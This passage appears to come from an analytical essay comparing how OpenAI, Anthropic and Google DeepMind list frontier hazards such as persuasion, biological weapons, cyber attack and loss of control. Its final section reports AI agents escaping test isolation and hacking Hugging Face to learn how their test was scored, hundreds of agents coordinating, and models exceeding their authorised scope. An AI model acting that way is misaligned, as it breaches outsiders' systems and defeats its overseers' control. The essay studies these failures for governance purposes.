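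Several of the critics Goldman and Kahn interviewed thought this was not enough. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored people at unusual risk, such as children and those in authoritarian states. A ban on political campaigning does little to protect children who trust a chatbot too much.

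Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was more concerned about timing. She said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models seemed to be approaching them. OpenAI's ratings partly support her concern, since its persuasion rating was one level below the one that would block a release. But the company had also rated GPT-4.5 medium for CBRN weapons, and it kept tracking biological and chemical ones. The new rules also allow OpenAI to release a model with a high rating if its safeguards are good enough, so keeping persuasion on the list would have restricted the company less than before.

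Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes a more convincing objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI, and points to the critical level of its original scale. Media labels and limits on campaigning may be adequate against cheaply produced opinion pieces, but they would be little use against a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. By the time such a model existed, it would be late to start designing tests. OpenAI could have relied on its usage rules for ordinary persuasion and kept a threshold for the extreme case.

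A threshold also commits a company in advance to act on a particular test result, while a usage rule leaves it more discretion over how strictly to enforce the rule and whether to change it. In late October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. Imperfectly followed rules can still do a lot of good, but OpenAI has not set a level of persuasive ability at which it must hold a model back until the rules work better.

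### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if somebody could misuse its manipulative abilities to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of people's interactions with the model. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale. According to the announcement, the threshold builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

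A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this capability, some with human participants (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The company may consider how often people have attempted such misuse.

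Google DeepMind put the hazard on its list while it was still learning how to measure it, whereas Anthropic decided to wait. Waiting leaves outsiders with no commitment to hold the company to. But an early threshold tends to be vague, which leaves the company a lot of room to decide that a model has not crossed it. "High stakes contexts" could include voting, medical care or banking, and people could easily disagree about how large a change in belief is "substantial".

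The wording also seems to fit conversation better than mass propaganda. If a political group used a model to write ten million social media posts, it is not obvious that any change in readers' beliefs would count as happening "over the course of interactions with the model", since the readers never spoke to it. OpenAI's 2026 definition, by contrast, explicitly includes influence operations and election interference, so the two companies' categories may not cover the same cases even though they share a name.

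In April 2026, Google DeepMind kept manipulation in version 3.1 of its framework. It also introduced lower thresholds, meant to catch significant risks before they become severe, for CBRN weapons and for AI research and misalignment. It has not yet set any for manipulation or cyber attack, but says it may add more as its threat models develop.

### What the experiments show

There is good evidence that AI can change people's minds. In one of the best-known experiments, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo try to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation. On average their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. This is impressive because conspiracy theorists have a reputation for ignoring evidence. But the model was arguing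 for the truth, and it may be harder to produce a lasting belief in something false.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models, covering 707 political issues in total. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

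This suggests that an ordinary model's score may understate the danger. If further training can make a model 50% more persuasive, a developer has to test a version deliberately trained to persuade, much as it would for biology or hacking. Somebody who only wants a model to win arguments may also end up with one that makes more false claims.

None of this shows how much harm persuasive AI would do at scale. A figure like "51 per cent more persuasive" leaves out the starting point. If an ordinary model moved people's opinions by 4 points on a 100-point scale, one that was 51 per cent more persuasive would move them by about 6. That might matter a great deal in a close election, but it would not mean that the model could make people believe anything. Estimating the harm would also require knowing how many people a campaign could reach, how long the effects would last, whether people would act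 on their new opinions and how much damage would follow if they did.

A political campaign has to find people and get them to listen, whereas people in an experiment have agreed to take part and are usually paying attention. The campaign's opponents can use AI too, so some of the effects may cancel out. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots by choice, so anyone who controlled a popular chatbot, or tampered with it, would already have an audience. Usage rules for customers offer little protection against this, since the manipulator wouldn't be a customer.

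The experiments are therefore better evidence that AI can persuade people than that the hazard is severe. They make it harder to argue that persuasion cannot be measured, but they give no reason to think it would meet OpenAI's severity floor, and it isn't clear what experiment would.

### Maynard's explanation

Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies at Arizona State University, uses persuasion as his main example in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026). He defines an "orphan risk" as one that matters to society but falls outside what companies' safety work is organised to address. The paper compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard produced an earlier version with Anthropic's model Fable 5, then spent three days rewriting it on his own.

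He identifies four filters that affect which risks stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The first two are hardly in dispute, because they are among OpenAI's tests. Auditability is roughly whether an outsider could check that a company has dealt with a risk. Competitive cost is how much dealing with the risk would disadvantage the company relative to its rivals. Neither of these is among OpenAI's tests, so the evidence for them has to come from which risks companies include and leave out.

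Persuasion partly fits both filters. An auditor would struggle to decide whether a model was too persuasive because there is no agreed limit, and a company that made its chatbot less persuasive might also make it a worse tutor or sales assistant. But Google DeepMind sells chatbots in the same market and added the category anyway, and OpenAI has accepted substantial costs to address other hazards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. The monitoring came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so a public failure may lead a company to accept costs it would otherwise avoid. The evidence that persuasion was dropped because of competitive cost is still mostly circumstantial.

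Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". The overlap measure gives a rough idea of its size. OpenAI's own framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and AI self-improvement. Its document for regulators covers CBRN weapons, cyber attack, manipulation and loss of control. If self-improvement and loss of control are separate categories, the two lists share two of five categories. If self-improvement counts as part of loss of control, as in the regulatory document, they share three of four, and only manipulation is missing from OpenAI's own framework. Google DeepMind's own list includes all four categories in OpenAI's regulatory document, so it has almost no gap by this measure.

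### Law or evidence?

Maynard argues that persuasion returned to OpenAI's documents because regulators in California and the European Union had begun to influence which risks companies publicly list. He sees little evidence that the risk itself suddenly increased between April 2025 and May 2026.

He is almost certainly right about OpenAI. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the EU's AI Act. The framework defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which closely follows the Code's wording. The Code is the main reason manipulation is included, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

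OpenAI's treatment of manipulation also looks like compliance. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories and sets out three tiers of capability for each, but it does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may be a better remedy than testing models beforehand, which is essentially the position it took when it removed persuasion in 2025. It sets no threshold for manipulation and cites no new evidence, although the large study by Hackenburg and colleagues had come out the year before.

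OpenAI did not restore persuasion to its own framework either. It was rewriting that framework by August 2026, but Constantin attributes the rewrite to a new model that had nearly reached a critical threshold for cyber attack.

Google DeepMind added its threshold in September 2025, about two months after the EU published the Code, which Google had agreed to sign. The timing fits Maynard's explanation. But the company credited its own research, put manipulation in its own framework and built tests for it, which is more than OpenAI did with the same legal incentive. Google DeepMind may have acted when it did because of the law and based what it wrote on its research. The public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

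Even where the law was decisive, the regulators' list is not independent evidence that manipulation is one of the most pressing risks. In April 2025, the month OpenAI dropped persuasion, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft of the Code had downgraded testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from a requirement to a voluntary consideration, according to Goldman and Kahn. The final text included manipulation, but if the negotiations had gone differently, OpenAI would probably have had little reason to write about it again.

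## Biological and chemical weapons: the most widely covered hazard

Persuasion has moved on and off the lists, but biological weapons have been on nearly all of them from the start. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, only Cohere's leaves them out. The evidence mostly suggests that companies listed these weapons because the worst case is so bad, not because they had observed what AI lets people do. Companies have learned surprisingly little from three years of testing about how likely that worst case is. If they had reached this agreement through observation, it would be the best example of the learning that the prediction expects.

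### From four kinds of weapon to one or two

OpenAI made chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats one of its four tracked categories in December 2023. Governments and armed forces have used this grouping since long before modern AI for weapons that can cause mass casualties, but the four kinds of weapon pose very different problems for an attacker with a chatbot. For example, someone with good instructions for a nuclear weapon would still need to obtain fissile material.

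OpenAI gave similar reasons when it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories in April 2025. It noted that basic information about nuclear weapon design is already public, but that building a working weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. It still trains its models to refuse to help with such weapons. Based on severity, it also prioritised nuclear over radiological research and biological over chemical testing. It now uses the results of its biological tests to judge both biological and chemical capability, so it mainly measures one of the four original hazards.

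Anthropic narrowed its testing before it narrowed its list of weapons. The CBRN section of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 already concentrated on biological threats. A year later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described the category as chemical and biological weapons. The changelog to Anthropic's policy gives no reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons.

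This is probably the clearest case of narrowing in any framework. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, accepted the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats. OpenAI's reasons are also sensible, but they concern physical barriers, severity and the difficulty of testing. OpenAI did not say that it had tested its models on nuclear weapons and found them unhelpful. The narrowing also applied only to the company's own framework, and the document it wrote for regulators in May 2026 listed all four kinds of weapon again.

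### What counts as dangerous help

Companies describe the danger in terms of "uplift", meaning how much more an attacker could do with a model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that six member companies used slight variations on one threshold. A model reaches that threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon. The Forum based this finding on the companies' frameworks and on discussions with experts from universities, industry and government.

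The thresholds look less alike when it comes to measuring anything. These are four of them, as they stood in May 2025:

| Company | Who would be getting the help | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | a novice with a basic technical background | tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | people with a basic science or engineering background | online resources from 2023 |
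| Amazon | someone who is not an expert in the subject | other publicly available research and tools |
| Google DeepMind | an attacker with few resources | not specified |

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose that 2 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 6 in 100 with everything available today, and 8 in 100 with a new model. The new model makes success four times as likely as it was in 2021, but only a third more likely than it is today. Comparing models with a fixed year guards against risk creep, but the Frontier Model Forum thinks this may become too rigid, and treats the right comparison as an open question.

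No one has settled how much uplift is "significant", either. The Forum admits that developers have to use their own judgement. It adds that information alone may not help an attacker much, since they would still need a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly as a signal to investigate further or add safeguards. This means a company can agree to the threshold without believing that an attack is likely.

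### The laboratory trial

In 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest at RAND, an American think tank, made one of the first careful attempts to measure uplift. They had teams play attackers planning a large biological attack, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models are now very old, and a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

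Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without protocols or teaching, on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

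The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three developers, helped pay for the trial. The funders advised on the design but did not control it.

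Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Four people in the AI group completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so this result alone is very weak evidence about whether AI helps.

The partial results were better for AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But its members struggled to assemble DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while the people without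 it became more convinced that it would have helped.

This is very different from what we would expect from tests of the models alone, since leading models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write those tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Much laboratory skill is also easier to learn by watching someone.

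### How to read the interval

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

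If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. The low end would mean that AI hinders novices, and the high end that it more than doubles the number who succeed. The researchers put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent, so it would be wrong to report that the trial found no uplift. The trial also did not find that AI gives beginners a virologist's skills, and a tenfold effect is very unlikely for these models and these users.

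The trial was also too small to answer the question reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance would require between 300 and 400 people in each group, depending on how strict the test is. That is at least four times as many novices as the trial had in its laboratory.

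The estimate could be off in either direction for a real attacker. The trial's tasks would be easier than a real attack because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to find their own materials or combine the tasks into one project, and did some tasks in simplified form. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker might use AI much better, although the heavier users in the trial did no better at growing cells.

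The models used in the trial are also now old. It ran from June to August 2025, and for most of it participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial. Anthropic alone has since released several generations of more capable models, and there seems to be no comparable public trial of any 2026 model. The researchers caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

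Even a precise estimate of uplift would leave out most of what determines expected harm. Suppose that, without AI, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a group of novices will kill a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year. If the chance of an attack rose in proportion to success in the laboratory, an uplift of 1.42 would add 420 expected deaths a year and an uplift of 2.62 would add 1,620, so even a "modest" effect could do great harm. But if the original chance were one in 100,000, the same uplifts would add about 4 and 16 expected deaths a year. A laboratory trial can narrow down the multiplier, but it doesn't measure how many people want to carry out such an attack, or how many would fail for other reasons.

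### Safeguards before proof

Companies acted before the trial. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. By July it was treating ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution.

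Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous uplift. Novices in the trial used the same model a few weeks later, with the safety filters off, and got little measurable benefit. That doesn't show the decision was wrong, because Anthropic had to choose before the results existed, and an interval that reaches 2.62 would not have ruled out dangerous uplift either.

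The two companies in effect add safeguards unless they have shown that a model is safe, so ambiguous results lead to full safeguards. If they added safeguards only after showing that a model was dangerous, the same results would lead to none. For a hazard that could kill millions, the companies' rule is easier to defend, but it also hinders useful research, because much of the knowledge that could help make a weapon also helps people make vaccines. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article from September 2026, reports that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, hands most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, so scientists with good reasons for asking get a weaker one.

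Anthropic now uses two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. Anthropic considers a model to have reached CB-2 if it could replace the world's leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

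Anthropic's 2026 findings are hedged. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which is not its most capable model, would give limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain. Mythos 5 was harder to judge. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

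How reassuring that is depends on the wording of the threshold, which has changed. In March 2025, Anthropic set its upper weapons threshold at the ability to substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for example by substantially speeding up existing processes. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have met that threshold, but it can more easily fall short of the current one, which requires the model to replace a scarce expert. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card came out, and said the aim was to "better track the threat model of concern".

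The newer wording is better in some ways. It specifies whose expertise the model has to replace and compares the model with the best AI of 2023, so two assessors would have a decent chance of agreeing. But outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic changed the threshold because it was poorly written and how far because it had become inconvenient as the models approached it. Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt over the company's highest capability levels is a reason to keep the second possibility in mind.

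The safeguards Anthropic promises for CB-2 are also weaker than those it recommends for the industry. It promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of request. Its industry recommendation would probably mean protecting model weights to roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

### Why the uncertainty lasts

In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and gave biology as its example. A laboratory trial it had supported did not resolve the ambiguity, and Anthropic noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic could still add safeguards to its own models, but it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

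More money would solve only part of this. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told The Irish Times, because nobody can run a test in which someone builds a weapon. Researchers have to test separate pieces with safe materials and guess how they fit together. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, says a jump in hacking ability is much easier to detect than a jump in biological ability, because the equivalent work in biology requires slow and costly laboratory experiments.

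Real attacks are also a poor guide because they are so rare. People who work on biological risk often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured thousands by releasing sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo underground in 1995. They fear that AI could make this kind of attack easier, or make a much worse one possible. But one chemical attack three decades ago gives almost no basis for estimating the chance of a biological one that kills a million people.

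Years without an attack do not help much in estimating the risk either. Ten years without a catastrophe have a 99 per cent probability if the annual chance is one in a thousand, and a 90 per cent probability if it is one in a hundred. A quiet decade would therefore raise the odds of the lower figure against the higher one by a factor of only about 1.1. Companies that waited for incidents before deciding whether the risk was ten times greater would probably find out only after a catastrophe had happened.

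### Prudence or a settled habit

All this makes a good case for agreeing on biological weapons before anyone knows how likely an attack is. People likewise buy fire insurance without knowing the chance of a fire, and they buy more when the house is worth more. OpenAI says in a footnote that, with new risks of severe harm, it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, but that they and policymakers were unprepared for the threats.

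Severity can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI no longer tracks nuclear weapons. Its reasons for moving them suggest that it also considers whether a model's help would remove the main obstacle. That help mostly wouldn't do so for a nuclear weapon, but it may for a biological one. This is a crude judgement about likelihood, and people could have made it before training any language models.

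A less flattering interpretation is that the list was fixed early and nothing since could have changed it. The best evidence for this is a forecasting study that accompanied the laboratory trial. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The forecasters overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them, yet no leading company appears to have relaxed its biological threshold as a result.

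Companies had good reasons not to act on the trial's reassuring result, since the trial was small and the models were out of date by the time the results appeared. But the same would be true of almost any trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish. If companies add safeguards after worrying results but always dismiss reassuring ones as too old or too small to count, the evidence can never lead them to relax their safeguards.

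Biological weapons are therefore strong evidence that the lists overlap and some evidence that they narrow. They are much weaker evidence on whether companies learn which hazards are most likely. So far, companies have mostly learned how to define a threshold and build a filter. A company could make it easier to learn about likelihood by stating in advance what results would change its policy. For example, it might promise to relax some restrictions if a large trial of current models put the upper end of the interval below 1.5, and to tighten them if the lower end rose above 2. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has put such a rule in its framework.

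## Cyber attacks and loss of control: company lists and the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other people's computers in a small number of incidents. There is no such record for AI-assisted biological attacks. If evidence ever leads companies to correct their lists of hazards, these incidents should. They changed how companies train and test their models, but as of mid-November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have added or removed any hazards because of them.

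Most frameworks treat cyber attack and loss of control as separate categories, but the two are hard to distinguish in practice. Developers use computer security to confine a model, so a model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at escaping the one it runs on.

### The lists before the incidents

OpenAI's first framework covered both cyber attack and autonomy. A model reached the critical level for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal instruction, escape current security, or do AI research entirely on its own. In April 2025 OpenAI split up the autonomy category. AI research became the tracked category of self-improvement, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and undermining safeguards also became research categories.

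OpenAI's reason was that it had not finished working out threat models and tests for them. This is somewhat reasonable, since a model that copies itself to another server has not yet hurt anyone, and a company needs some idea of what would happen next before it can set a threshold. But a research category only commits OpenAI to studying a capability and doesn't require it to withhold anything.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that autonomy was advancing much too fast for OpenAI to call it immature. He cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, whose results suggested that models were close to being able to replicate themselves. His larger objection was that a company that defends itself only against moves it can describe in detail would be unprepared for a capable autonomous system. OpenAI had also dropped its old category for "unknown unknowns", and would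 now revise the framework once such a danger became known.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a model that causes severe harm on its own, but only in one tracked category, cyber attack. Mowshowitz found it strange that a model rated High for biology or self-improvement would not need them too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another early critique, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. The agents of 2026 did their damage by hacking, so cyber attack was at least the right category to start with.

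Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. Version 2.2 of its policy kept cyber operations under evaluation without setting a formal threshold, so its "yes" for cyber attack in METR's 2025 comparison meant that it would keep testing but that no particular result would oblige it to act. The policy already covered misalignment. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how it had dealt with them. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said this was getting harder to rule out and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, even if the model had not reached the automation threshold.

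Google DeepMind added misalignment to its list in September 2025. It was concerned that a model might interfere with people's ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down.

### What the cyber tests found

A model's hacking ability is much easier to test than its biological ability, because a tester can let the model try to break into software. The test still leaves out a lot, such as whether the target's staff would notice the attack.

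*OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025, well before anything had gone wrong, OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a high risk and was setting up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if with little or no human guidance it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

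On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was about to release. By early September it had decided that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra, with its production safeguards off, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent. During testing Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

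A test stops being useful once a model scores 100 per cent, since the next model can't do better. The unknown vulnerabilities are stronger evidence because the training data could not have contained answers to them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, gave models a simulated environment in which some targets were out of bounds. It counted how often, without being asked, they completed a supply-chain attack on those targets (an attack through software that the target relies on). A pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, did this in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

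These numbers are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Both results could be right. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anything, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a hacking exercise. The Institute also counted completed attacks, and Sol may have attempted nearly as many as Astra but failed more often. If both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in about a fifth of those while Astra almost always succeeded, the results would look much like the Institute's. Astra would then be as obedient as Sol but far more dangerous when it disobeyed.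 It is therefore hard to tell how much of the increase to count as cyber attack risk and how much as loss of control.

### The breaches

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability that used Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber requests. The agents were meant to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for data that would help them score better. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

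METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

Some experts think "loss of control" is the wrong name for this incident. According to Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that talk of "rogue" models confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function. She said OpenAI had directed the models to do the task and given them access to do it. She is right that the incident isn't evidence of a hidden agenda, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack things and had made them more willing to do it.

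But loss of control, as the frameworks mostly use the term, doesn't require the AI to have an agenda, and a badly specified reward is better seen as one way of losing control than as an alternative to it. These agents acted outside their limits, and OpenAI couldn't stop them because it didn't know what they were doing. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

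Anthropic found the same kind of problem when it looked. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). This disclosure followed OpenAI's, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If breaches can go unreported for three months, the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard companies search for them, and a company with no known incidents may have searched less.

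After the Hugging Face breach, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that some experts thought the models might have crossed into OpenAI's most dangerous risk category. OpenAI never rated Sol Critical, and it said that Astra had played no part in the attack. Whether the models crossed the threshold depends largely on whether Hugging Face counts as a "well-protected" target. The threshold also describes what a model can do, whereas hundreds of agents carried out this attack together. One copy of a model might fall short of the threshold while 700 copies, sharing what they learn, exceed it.

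### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed its procedures quickly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company had also put its largest planned training run on hold. It required stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and began building systems to attack its own defences continuously.

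The biggest change was in monitoring. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every test or training run in which models used tools. Now it monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at Sol's level or above. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

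In September OpenAI's new monitoring caught a model in training that had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This was progress, because in July the victim had noticed first, but the model had still got further than it should have. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The same article describes a central system that lets OpenAI stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

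OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, brings these procedures together. The company now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

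The lists of hazards are another matter:

| Company | Latest evidence of its list | Cyber attack | Loss of control or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | tracked category | no tracked category; related capabilities became research categories in 2025 |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | no threshold | threshold for misaligned AI |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | threshold | threshold, in one domain with AI research |

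In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together and better reflect future models. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed a new model against the same three tracked categories. OpenAI did revise its Model Spec in October, making faithfulness to human intent the foundation. CNA links the revision to growing scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach. But the Model Spec does not determine which hazards the company tests for.

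The latest version of Google DeepMind's safety policy came out before the July breach. Anthropic's version 3.4 dates from the month the company disclosed its own incidents, so Anthropic had probably written it before the disclosure.

For cyber attack, it probably doesn't matter that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists stayed the same, because both already included the hazard. The answer is less clear for Anthropic, which has no cyber threshold even though its models broke into real organisations. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in July 2026, it published a detailed list of the cyber harms that the model's filters are and are not designed to block. Anthropic thus manages the hazard through its products and leaves it out of its thresholds, much as OpenAI did with persuasion. But a filter on what customers ask for would not have prevented a breach during one of Anthropic's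 own tests.

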